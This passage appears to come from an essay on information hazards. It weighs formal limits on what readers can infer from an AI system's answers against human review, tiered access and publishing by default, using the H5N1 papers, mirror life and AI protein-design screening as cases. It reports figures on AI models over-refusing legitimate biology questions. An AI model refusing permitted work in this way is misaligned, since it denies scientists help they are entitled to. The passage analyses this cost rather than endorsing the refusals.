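Because a system's answers can vary at random, Glukhov and colleagues limit the expected leakage, which is the average over the answers the system might give. For a fixed number of questions, this average must stay below the limit for every reader in a stated collection, each with particular starting beliefs, whatever questions they ask. Leaving a well-informed reader out of the collection can make the guarantee worthless, much as Dalenius's goal fails once somebody knows about Gross and the Lithuanians.

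Checking every combination of questions would take far too long, but there is a proven upper bound on the total leak. If each answer alone leaks at most L on average, k answers leak at most k × L, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term disappears if the truth fully determines what the system would answer. Suppose the forbidden answers include the name of every compound. A yes or no about one of the 200 compounds then leaks about 0.03 on average, so the bound for 199 such answers is about 6.3. This is slightly above the actual leak of 5.3, since the 199 answers together settle the question.

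To show that a system could stay within a limit L, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomized response, a survey technique from 1965 in which people answer sensitive questions partly at random. Their version gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. t is L divided by the most that any single answer could leak on average, capped at 1. Honest users get only a fraction t of the system's normal usefulness if blanks are worthless to them.

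That fraction can be tiny. If the operator of the tank system allows a total leakage of 0.5 over 50 questions, L is 0.01. Since naming the compound leaks 5.3, the system would give a real answer only about once in every 530 questions. A reader who asked for the name 50 times would still have about a 9% chance of getting it, even though the average leakage, about 0.48, would be within the limit. A limit on average leakage is therefore a poor safeguard when a single successful reader can post the answer online.

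Unlike ordinary refusals, random blanks pose no signaling hazard as long as the system leaves every kind of question blank equally often. Blanking only sensitive questions would keep the system much more useful but would bring the signaling hazard back.

A cleverer method might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues also proved a ceiling that applies to any method that keeps within the limit. What an honest user can learn from an answer is at most the sum of three quantities:

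- the limit L;
- the uncertainty about the user's own question that would remain if the user already knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- whatever the answer teaches about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

An engineer who wants to know which compound weakens the coating is asking the forbidden question. Knowing the forbidden answer would leave the engineer with no uncertainty, and every compound's name is forbidden, so the last two quantities are zero. The engineer, like the saboteur, can therefore learn no more than L. For a historian of medieval shipping, the second quantity is large and the theorem hardly restricts the system. The restriction therefore falls on the people whose work is closest to the danger, who are often the ones trying to prevent it.

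Some recent training methods seem to reduce a model's usefulness much less. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that one of them suppressed hazardous answers while keeping 93% of the original models' score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for helping with a sensitive request in general terms while leaving out dangerous detail. Both methods work on single answers, so these results are not evidence that a limit on total leakage would reduce usefulness only slightly.

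### Readers who already know the answer

Glukhov and colleagues did not apply their measure to Bostrom's modes of transfer, but its formula cannot capture attention hazards, where the harm comes from pointing out something the reader already believes. A reader who is already certain of a forbidden answer has the same belief before and after seeing a model's response, so the leakage is ln(1), which is zero. Glukhov and colleagues also excluded from their tests questions on which the simulated reader was nearly certain from the start. This makes sense for measuring what readers learn from a model, but it removes the cases that matter for attention hazards.

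The review of 50 old weaknesses ranks the household compound first. A saboteur who has read all the old papers already believes that each weakness is real, so the review reveals nothing about any of them. Its ranking could still spare the saboteur about two dozen failed attempts.

The operator could close part of this gap by adding "Which known weakness does the most damage?" to the list of forbidden questions. A reader who had thought all 50 weaknesses equally likely would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 1 after reading the review, a leak of about 3.9. But tank owners need that ranking to decide what to fix first, and the theorem's limit would apply to them as well as to the saboteur.

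Adding to the list doesn't help when the reader knows the answer but has never thought about it. Someone may have read years ago that the compound weakens the coating, and would say so if asked, but has never considered it as a way to do harm. A reminder changes what they are thinking about without changing any belief that the formula measures. The formula also misses the effect of the vivid account of the collapsing tank, which changes what readers want rather than what they believe.

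### Questions nobody thought to list

The formula also works only for questions that somebody has already listed. A new idea hazard therefore falls outside the limit if the idea answers a question that nobody had thought to forbid. A list of forbidden items has the same weakness.

The operator does not have to know the forbidden answers in advance, though, because Glukhov and colleagues allow them to be defined by a description, such as all texts that contain a working piece of malware. A general question about toxicity could therefore cover the barnacle compound, as a rule on toxicity figures would. General questions can also catch some new ideas. If the list includes "Is there a cheap way to weaken this coating?", the one-sentence claim about a household compound might raise a reader's belief in "yes" from 0.05 to 0.95, a leakage of about 2.8. General questions would miss only the ideas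 that open up a kind of danger nobody had considered, but these may be the most serious.

Privacy researchers have also had to work with lists. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) explains that in the Pufferfish framework, whoever holds the data must specify the secrets to protect, such as "Bob has cancer". *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) treats differential privacy as the special case that protects every difference of one record and assumes nothing about the reader's prior beliefs. A census bureau using differential privacy protects Jessie's whole record, so it doesn't need to predict which facts about her will turn out to be embarrassing. Kifer and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people can later change their minds about which inferences would harm them. A laboratory can't protect a dangerous discovery this way, because the discovery has no equivalent record that the laboratory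 could protect without knowing what it contained.

The laboratory could try to make up for this by listing more and broader questions, but by the theorem, each forbidden question sets a ceiling on what honest users can learn, and the lowest ceiling applies. Adding a question can therefore lower the ceiling but never raise it. If the list forbade every answer to every question, the limit L would apply to whatever any reader wanted to know, which is close to Dalenius's goal extended from individuals to all of science. Usefulness would suffer long before that point, since "Which substances harm people?" is only one entry and toxicologists ask it every day.

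## The case for human review and restricted access

A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask a system the same question. A limit on what readers can infer restricts both as if each were the poisoner, whereas a reviewer who knows which one is asking can answer the first and refuse the second. This makes it attractive to let people decide, case by case, what to release, to whom and when.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) found no "bright lines" separating facts that could only do harm from the rest. An account of how a common medicine works looks benign but could help someone counteract it, while an alarming result can prompt work on better protection. The danger also depends on who might misuse a fact. A few highly skilled attackers probably already know an easily discovered fact, so publishing it mostly helps everyone else. But if the likely attackers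 are numerous and unskilled, publishing it could help the many who would never have discovered it on their own.

In the tank example, suppose the only people who want to damage tanks are military engineers with the staff to test all 200 household compounds in a week. Withholding the exposure table would delay them by a week and leave tank owners uninformed. If the danger instead comes from amateurs who would give up after a few failed tests, withholding the table protects the tanks well. A program that sees only the text cannot tell these cases apart. The rule on predicted harm could in principle, but somebody would have to supply it with facts about the attackers, many of which governments keep secret.

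Lewis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer ask how much a finding adds to what anyone can already look up. Misuse often takes several pieces of knowledge, so a piece matters more when the others are public, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. They also suggest asking whether an expensive technique will soon be cheap. When the answers are uncertain, they advise caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

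### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died.

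The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, what the journals should publish. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusion without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, it wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. Board members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the general conclusion alone would provide most of the benefit, since governments could begin to prepare for a natural pandemic.

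The plan lacked a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. The government had promised one because laboratories that monitor wild viruses could use the details. The journalist Declan Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals had agreed in principle to redact the papers, on condition that such a mechanism existed.

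In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They concluded that redaction was not viable, because nobody had a practical way to choose recipients in many countries, deliver the details and keep them confidential, and that creating one would take too long. Some also said that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed. The participants preferred full publication, after a delay for a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public. According to Butler, most of them were flu researchers. This gave them the expertise to judge the papers and an interest in seeing such work published. Butler also quotes the biodefense expert Richard Ebright, who saw little point in restricting papers that many flu researchers had already read.

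The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished field data and a classified briefing. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that the details might improve surveillance. They also feared that foreign partners would see the United States as hoarding information those partners needed. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon.

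In April, Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, accepted the board's advice to publish the H5N1 studies. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), he wrote that the information must reach those able to use it. But CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revision.

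The reversal is weak evidence on its own that expert judgment is unstable, since both the manuscripts and the evidence had changed. The 12-to-6 vote is more troubling. A reviewer's job is to judge whether a manuscript would help someone do harm, and eighteen specialists who read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings disagreed about that.

The board also did not see the papers until the experiments were over and copies were in circulation. Lewis and colleagues warn that publicly arguing about whether to suppress a finding draws attention to it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear. The majority and the minority both called for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. Without one, the board had to either release the findings to everyone or withhold them from almost everyone.

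### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image forms of the molecules in ordinary life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) called for a broad discussion of how to proceed. Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology. They wrote that somebody could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years, and they believed the danger would be extraordinary.

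Publishing the warning created an idea hazard and an attention hazard, since it told every reader that mirror bacteria might be possible and very harmful. The case for publishing rests largely on timing. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), a release from one of the institutes involved, said that scientists had begun early work toward creating these organisms but that the capability was at least a decade away. A hostile reader could do little with the idea for years, but a funder or a biologist could act on it immediately by not starting a project. A private warning would have missed anyone the authors did not know about, including students who had yet to choose a field.

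The Australian government used a similar argument in 2001, when researchers trying to control mouse populations got an unexpected and worrying result with a mouse virus. Lewis and colleagues report that the government considered publication safer partly because another group might otherwise do something similar without realizing the danger.

The head start may be shorter than the authors hoped. Nobody has yet made a mirror organism that can reproduce, but Chan and colleagues note that experts expect AI to help overcome some of the remaining obstacles. A reviewer who relies on a ten-year delay should therefore check every year or two whether ten years is still realistic.

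### Protein designs held by a third party

As described earlier, existing DNA screening tools missed some proteins that AI programs had redesigned. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* only after suppliers had improved their tools.

Co-author Eric Horvitz explained the decision in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The team borrowed a practice from software security, where someone who finds a "zero-day" (a flaw that nobody has fixed yet) tells the people who can fix it and keeps quiet until they have done so. The project began in late 2023. The team worked in confidence for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organizations and others, and delayed publication until October 2025, when the patches were in wide use.

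Even after the patches, details of how the tools had failed could still help someone look for the next failure. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity specialists. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The team published the paper in *Science* and placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that controls access to them.

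A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive data to the software itself. Anyone approved signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS may declassify material once the risk has fallen, and may transfer the material to another organization if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment, so the committee does not depend on yearly grants.

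This is close to the mechanism the influenza board wanted in 2012. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* points out that it also has the advantage that neither the authors nor the journal chooses the readers. Horvitz's account gives no figures for applications, committee refusals or waiting times. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the system admits the right people.

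Someone also has to decide which file belongs in which tier. James Diggans, another co-author, told a National Academies workshop that the field needs "more formal norms" for deciding which information hazards are significant. Without such norms, one committee may publish material that a committee elsewhere would restrict.

### Vetting, logs and delays

Tiered access usually begins with vetting. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the level of access to the level of risk, which would leave low-risk tools easy to obtain. The same tool may need different controls for different users. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one if the user can also order DNA, works inside a trusted institution or lets the system run experiments unsupervised. Insiders are a particular problem because they have already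 passed the checks.

Vetting can also be too strict. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and, with the journal's agreement, withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins did not work against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also limited the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claim about existing antitoxins, so the secrecy had delayed the discovery that the hazard was smaller than feared.

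Logs record what approved users do. A log could reveal that one user has asked about 150 household compounds in alphabetical order, even though each answer looked harmless. Chan and colleagues add that logs are only as useful as the process for examining them. Even a well-kept log helps more with a service than with a document, because the operator can close a user's account but cannot take back a table the user has copied.

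These measures require the developer to keep control of the system. Once anyone can download a model's files, nobody can log its use or withdraw access to it. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between how easily people could misuse a tool and how easily they could obtain it, which suggests that few developers based their release decisions on risk.

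Delay gives defenders time, but others may make the same discovery in the meantime. If an attacker has a 2% chance each month of independently finding the tank weakness, the chance over a six-month delay is about 11%. The delay is worth that risk if most owners replace their coatings in those six months, but not if they do nothing until the weakness is public.

If the laboratory tells defenders first, it has to decide how many to tell. Suppose each person who knows about the compound has a 0.1% chance of leaking the information in any month. If the laboratory tells ten people at the coating manufacturer, the chance of a leak within six months is about 6%. If it tells 400 tank owners, the chance is about 91%.

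A reviewer can respond by giving each group a different version. The manufacturer gets the full table, because it has to develop a better coating. The owners get a short list of approved cleaning products and a date for recoating. The list protects their tanks from a careless cleaning crew, and because it leaves out thousands of products, it does not single out the dangerous one. (The owners may resent this later, when they learn what the laboratory knew.)

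*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends restraint even before disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in screening software should take as few steps as possible toward an actual biological hazard, because a practical demonstration may add to the information hazard.

### Software flaws and biological questions in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were applying tiers to whole models. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access through a program called Daybreak.

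Restricting a model in this way differs from restricting a finding because nobody knows in advance which flaws a tester will find with a capable model, whereas the IBBIS committee knows what is in its files. Vetted testers therefore also need rules about whom to tell about the flaws they find and how long to wait. Without those rules, the company leaves the decision about disclosure to the testers.

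Practice was much less uniform for biological questions. BioTIER reserves its middle tier for verified scientists, but models differed widely in which requests they refused from ordinary users. A researcher who fails vetting at one company could therefore put the same question to another company's model.

### Reviewing 722 manuscripts

Human review takes time, and OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026. Most are probably harmless, but a reviewer has to examine them to tell which.

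In March 2012, the influenza board's eighteen voting members met for two days to review two manuscripts. At eight hours a day, that is 288 person-hours, or 144 per manuscript, not counting the earlier review or the meeting in Geneva. At the same rate, 722 manuscripts would take about 104,000 person-hours, or roughly 65 years of work for one person.

Nobody would propose that much scrutiny for a theorem about prime numbers. But even if one mathematician spent just four hours on each manuscript, looking only for possible misuse, the review would take 2,888 hours, or almost two years at 30 hours a week. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, so the reviewer wouldn't need to confirm that those results are correct, but would still have to judge whether they could help someone break a code.

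The AI Scientist's workshop paper cost around $140 to produce. A four-hour review by an expert paid $100 an hour would cost $400, nearly three times as much, and a laboratory under pressure would be tempted to skip it.

Defenders of human review can answer that experts should concentrate on a few cases. If one person spends ten minutes on each of the 722 manuscripts and sends 5% of them to three reviewers for eight hours each, the total is about 980 hours, which ten people could finish in a little over three weeks. Mathematicians lose little by waiting three weeks for a theorem. The ten-minute check is the weak point, because if seven manuscripts were hazardous and the first reader recognized 70% of them, about two would still be released.

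A program could do the first sorting faster, but it would need a list, a risk estimate or some other rule, and would miss whatever that rule missed. Lewis and colleagues advise anticipating hazards before the work starts, which seems more promising. If the 722 manuscripts came from 30 lines of research, experts could assess the 30 plans and then closely read only the manuscripts from plans that worried them. This would catch fewer hazards in fields where systems often find things that nobody planned, as in the barnacle case.

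Steady output is harder to manage than a single release. If a laboratory's AI system drafts 100 reports a week and its reviewers can clear 60, more than 2,000 will be waiting after a year. The laboratory then has to slow the system down, hire more reviewers or let them read less carefully, and the last option is the easiest to take unnoticed.

### When the most optimistic laboratory decides

Careful review at one laboratory achieves little if another makes the same discovery and publishes it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone and each judges independently whether the action would do good. A harmful action then happens if even one party mistakenly judges it to be good.

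Suppose the true value of publishing a finding is −1, so everyone would be better off without it. Each laboratory independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. One laboratory would publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one publishes rises to 58% with five laboratories and 97% with 20, even though each is as careful as before. AI systems worsen the problem by increasing the number of laboratories that can reach a given result.

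Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that parties in this position should be more willing to defer to one another. If the five laboratories voted and followed the majority, they would publish only about 3% of the time. But a laboratory that calls a vote has to tell the other four what the finding is. A trusted committee like the one at IBBIS could collect the estimates in confidence. A laboratory can also correct for the curse on its own by demanding stronger grounds for publishing. If each of the five published only when its estimate was above about 0.8, the chance that at least one published would fall back to 16%.

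Those who favor openness can point to the opposite problem, that if any one of the five laboratories can block publication, the most pessimistic one decides. All five would approve a finding whose true value is +1 only 42% of the time. A single veto on the influenza board would have stopped Fouchier's paper, which two thirds of the members wanted published. A majority vote avoids both problems, provided the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same literature and the same AI model, they may make the same mistake, and voting will not correct it.

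### What reviewers can do about each mode

Restricted access works best against data hazards. In the tank example, the laboratory can send the exposure table to the coating manufacturer and withhold it from everyone else, although someone could still leak it.

Idea hazards are much harder to restrict. Anyone who hears the one-sentence claim can repeat all of it from memory, so access tiers and confidentiality agreements offer little protection after the first leak. Reviewers can delay the claim's release or give owners instructions that do not reveal it. The influenza board did not try to withhold the idea even in December 2011, when it wanted to withhold every important detail.

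Unlike a list, a human editor can reduce an attention hazard by changing what a paper emphasizes. Lewis and colleagues suggest that authors may refrain from highlighting a possible misuse. The editor of the review of 50 old weaknesses could put them in alphabetical order and send the ranking only to tank owners. The editor has to do this quietly and early, because a public dispute over the ranking would draw more attention than the ranking itself.

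A reviewer who understands what the workflow for finding weaknesses can do may put it in a restricted tier, even though it names no compound or coating. But many kinds of engineers have good uses for it, so the list of approved users would soon grow long, and each person added could leak it.

Signaling hazards remain a problem, because a locked file shows that its owner thinks the contents are dangerous, and the IBBIS arrangement is public. Tiered access does help the engineers who maintain tanks, since verified engineers get answers that a blanket rule would deny them. Outsiders can still learn something from which questions require verification, unless the operator requires it for every question about coatings.

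The vivid account of the collapse only needs an editor to cut it down to the two-line notice. Vetting its readers would be pointless because the account contains no secret.

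## The case for publishing by default

Supporters of openness would publish the tank finding unless somebody gave a specific reason to hold it back. The laboratory would not have to prove the finding was safe. The default makes little difference when the right decision is obvious, but it determines what happens to every manuscript that reviewers cannot judge or have no time to read, which could be most of a batch of 722.

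People who favor publishing by default mostly accept that true findings can hurt people, but they think a general habit of secrecy would do more harm than it prevented.

### Bostrom's second response

Bostrom outlined the cautious and open responses in more detail at the end of *Information Hazards*. Under the cautious response, people would give up the unquestioning commitment to truth that universities profess and decide which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Outsiders would take part in these decisions because scholars tend to favor their own fields.

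The case for publishing by default rests on the benefits that the pursuit of knowledge has brought and the danger of tying research to someone's fixed idea of the social good. Its supporters can accept all of Bostrom's examples of harmful truths and still believe that people do better on balance by protecting free inquiry. Bostrom gave this view some support when he wrote that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge.

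He also suggested that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard, specifically a norm hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting are valuable but fragile, and they could break down if people allowed themselves convenient exceptions or excused violations too readily.

Suppose the laboratory in the tank example has announced that it is testing 200 household compounds. If its report covers only 199, anyone with the original list can identify the dangerous one. If the report covers all 200 and falsely says that none weakens the coating, a cleaning crew may rely on it. The laboratory could publish nothing, but engineers would then lose 199 useful results. Once laboratories start publishing false reports, readers can no longer tell whether a published "no effect" is what the experiment found.

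This argument is strong against false reports but weaker against a laboratory that openly says it has left something out. Bostrom listed exceptions that people already accept, such as trade secrets, national security and the anonymity of patients and reviewers, and science still functions with them. He did not estimate how much damage a further exception would do. A narrow exception that outsiders set in advance is probably less harmful than one that a laboratory invents when a result embarrasses it.

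### Who gains from secrecy

Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quoted "The Weapon of Openness", an essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argued that access to deeper secrets brings status, so people who rise in a culture of secrecy learn to use secrecy to advance themselves. Kantrowitz found it unsurprising that these people regard publication as a threat to national security. According to Bostrom, Kantrowitz claimed that a country does better with openness, at least in peacetime, even if it cares only about military strength and its rivals stay secretive.

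Kantrowitz's claim is plausible for research that many outsiders can check and improve, and much less so for the details of a particular defense. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a comparison by the legal scholar Peter Swire between public software and land mines. Flaws in public software are hard to keep secret, and programmers who hear of a flaw can fix it, so openness helps the defenders. An army that published the location of its land mines would gain almost nothing, because outsiders have little to teach it about them.

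His point about motives applies to companies as well as governments. If the laboratory tells the coating manufacturer about the tank weakness first, the manufacturer has a commercial reason to keep it quiet for as long as possible. Scientists also have a personal reason to publish, because it can help their careers. An independent committee, like the one that controls access to the protein designs, helps with both conflicts of interest.

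Secrecy can also hide the evidence needed to judge whether it is justified. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) notes that evaluators of AI systems' biological and chemical abilities report their results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive. Much of the relevant data is also classified. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a restriction is necessary.

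### When a finding helps defenders

Software engineers often publish the flaws they find, and users are safer as a result. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether the same reasoning holds in other fields by asking whether publishing a piece of knowledge does more to promote misuse or to prevent it. They left aside the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a finding may still be worth publishing even if doing so promotes more misuse than it prevents.

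How much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" gain most, because they are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it. Suppose 1,000 people want to damage a tank. If 900 of them could not use the exposure table and 20 would have identified the compound without it, publication helps the other 80. Who gains most also depends on what is published. A new insight is most useful to experts who narrowly missed it, while working code is most useful to people who could not have written it.

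How much defenders gain also depends on what they already know and can use. In addition, it depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ most on these last two points:

| Knowledge | Available defense | Putting it in place |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
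| A flaw in master-key locks | Replacing the whole system | One building at a time |
| A way to imitate a voice | Detection, which is costly and makes mistakes | Monitoring calls, or persuading people not to trust voices |
| A centrifuge design for enriching uranium | No adequate defense against the resulting bomb | Shelters, which the design does not help anyone build |

In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published the lock flaw, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He was following the custom in computer security, where flaws are cheaper to fix than they are in locks.

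Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were borrowing computer security's disclosure customs too freely. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision also drew on computer security. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code because they thought defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was pointless.

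The difference, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognizing people by their voices is a useful habit that no software update can replace. Detection software helps, but attackers can also use it to select fakes that evade it. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the fakes it recognized, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The defenders were also often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they had less to learn from publication.

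Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were considering methods for building AI systems. A scientific AI system may produce findings in any field, so its operator would have to apply their framework to each kind of finding separately. Publishing software flaws may also become harder to justify if AI systems find them faster than programmers can patch them.

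The tank coating resembles the locks. If owners recoat each tank every ten years and do not speed up when warned, a six-month warning will protect only about 5% of the tanks from sabotage. But the same warning could prevent most of the accidents, because a cleaning crew can stop using the compound the day it hears of the danger. The case for publishing here therefore depends on whether accidents or sabotage would do more damage.

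### Secrecy among AI safety researchers

Some researchers in AI safety complain that secrecy is slowing their field. An insight that helps people understand an AI system may also help them build a more capable one, so others in the field share such insights only with trusted colleagues. The critics argue that progress usually comes from many people building on one another's work, including people nobody would have thought to trust. A small circle of insiders soon has more work than it can review, and newcomers cannot correct or extend work they never see. Researchers who make AI systems more capable have mostly shared their results freely, which puts a secretive safety field at a further disadvantage.

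A field that depends on a few insights from individuals loses less by sharing its work with only a small group. Claude Shannon, for example, worked out the central results of information theory largely by himself. The critics' point about feedback is stronger. Someone who wrongly hides a harmless idea may never learn of the mistake, while someone who wrongly publishes a dangerous one may see the consequences.

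*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an especially demanding norm for handling "exfohazards", information that one person can safely know but that becomes dangerous when many people know it. Under this norm, if a colleague confides an idea she considers exfohazardous, the listener should keep it secret even if he finds it trivial or absurd, unless he already knew it or later discovers it independently. Without such a norm, the post argues, people would share ideas only with those who already agree with them.

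That is a reasonable aim, but the norm also stops the listener from publishing a refutation. A mistaken fear could then last for years, much as secrecy about the botulinum toxin delayed the discovery that existing antitoxins worked. One commenter suggested that a listener who would have found the idea alone within a week should have to keep quiet for only a week. This would let people share obvious ideas quickly, but it relies on them to judge honestly what they would have discovered.

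### What refusals cost scientists

An AI system that answers questions cautiously will refuse some questions from legitimate users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate, by scientists doing research or students learning. In the 2026 tests, most models refused very few harmless prompts, and the most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused about 34 of 144.

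Those figures leave out some of the refusals that qualified scientists would face. Marshall and colleagues tested the models as an ordinary user would find them, so they counted refusals of the 149 middle-tier prompts, which are meant for verified scientists, as correct. A virologist without verified access would get the same refusals. Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 prompts across the two restricted tiers, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 149. A qualified scientist has a legitimate claim to answers to all 293 prompts in the middle and open tiers, and the model would have refused at least 169 of them, or about 58%.

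Verified access would remove most of that burden. If the model answered all middle-tier prompts from vetted scientists, they would face only about 34 refusals, all of harmless prompts, or about 12% of the 293. The numbers therefore support better vetting at least as much as they support answering everyone.

BioTIER counts refusals, but the count is only a rough measure of the harm they cause. A refusal wastes two minutes if the answer is in a textbook, but it does far more harm if a student drops the question or a laboratory moves its work to a model with weaker safeguards.

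### Is the information already available?

Another argument for openness is that secrecy is futile, because anyone who wants the dangerous information can get it elsewhere. For biology, its supporters can point to three figures in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues write that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high misuse potential, that 61.5% of these were fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards. Each percentage has a different denominator:

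| Figure | Denominator | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| 23% with high misuse potential | 57 state-of-the-art tools | 13 |
| 61.5% fully open source | The 13 tools with high misuse potential | 8 |
| 3% with any safeguards | 375 tools in a separate survey | About 11 |

The counts of 57 and 13 come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, and the 61.5% works out to only eight of the 13 tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains that the 57 were finalists from 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give 1,107), so they are not a typical sample.

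It also partly reflects how the analysts rated the tools. According to Bengio and colleagues, the high ratings depended on accessibility as well as dangerous capabilities, so an open tool was more likely to be among the 13. Chan and colleagues cite the lack of correlation between dangerous capabilities and accessibility, which is better evidence that developers do not restrict access to the most dangerous tools.

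Other counts of safeguards give similar results. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards, although the most capable models tended to have more. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 newer models. Safeguards were documented for 95% of the leading general-purpose language models but for 1.4% of the rest, or fewer than 20 models. Many of the models without safeguards may not need them, so these percentages do not show how many dangerous tools lack protection. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

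Publication can also be partial. In the same survey, 58% of the models had public code for running them, but only 23% had published weights, the learned numbers that let others use a model without retraining it. Epoch AI itself removed the safeguard information from its public database and shares it only with people who have a legitimate interest. A public list of unprotected models would be an attention hazard, even though most of the models are easy to find.

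A bigger problem for the futility argument is that a published finding can save testing that a public tool leaves to the user. Bengio and colleagues note that designs from AI tools often fail and need real-world testing. If one design in 50 works, someone who starts with an open design tool has to test about 50 on average to find one that does. A published report that confirms a working design reduces that to a single test.

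Repeating an already public finding can still create an attention hazard, and a clear summary saves the reader work. Bengio and colleagues say that general-purpose AI systems let novices find and understand public information faster than with internet searches alone. How much this changes what attackers do is a separate question, and the fact that the information was already online does not settle it.

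Some of the information is not online. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND plan for preventing AI-enabled biological weapons, told Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that drug and biotechnology companies keep many of their tools and much of their data private. She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. If she is right, the material already public is a reason for laboratories to be more careful about what they add.

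A related argument is that another laboratory will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration and suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five laboratories hold the same dangerous result and each publishes because the other four might, the result comes out even though all five could have withheld it. This is the right question for anyone writing a policy, but it is less helpful to a laboratory that knows a rival's paper will appear next week, because withholding its own paper would protect people for a few days at most.

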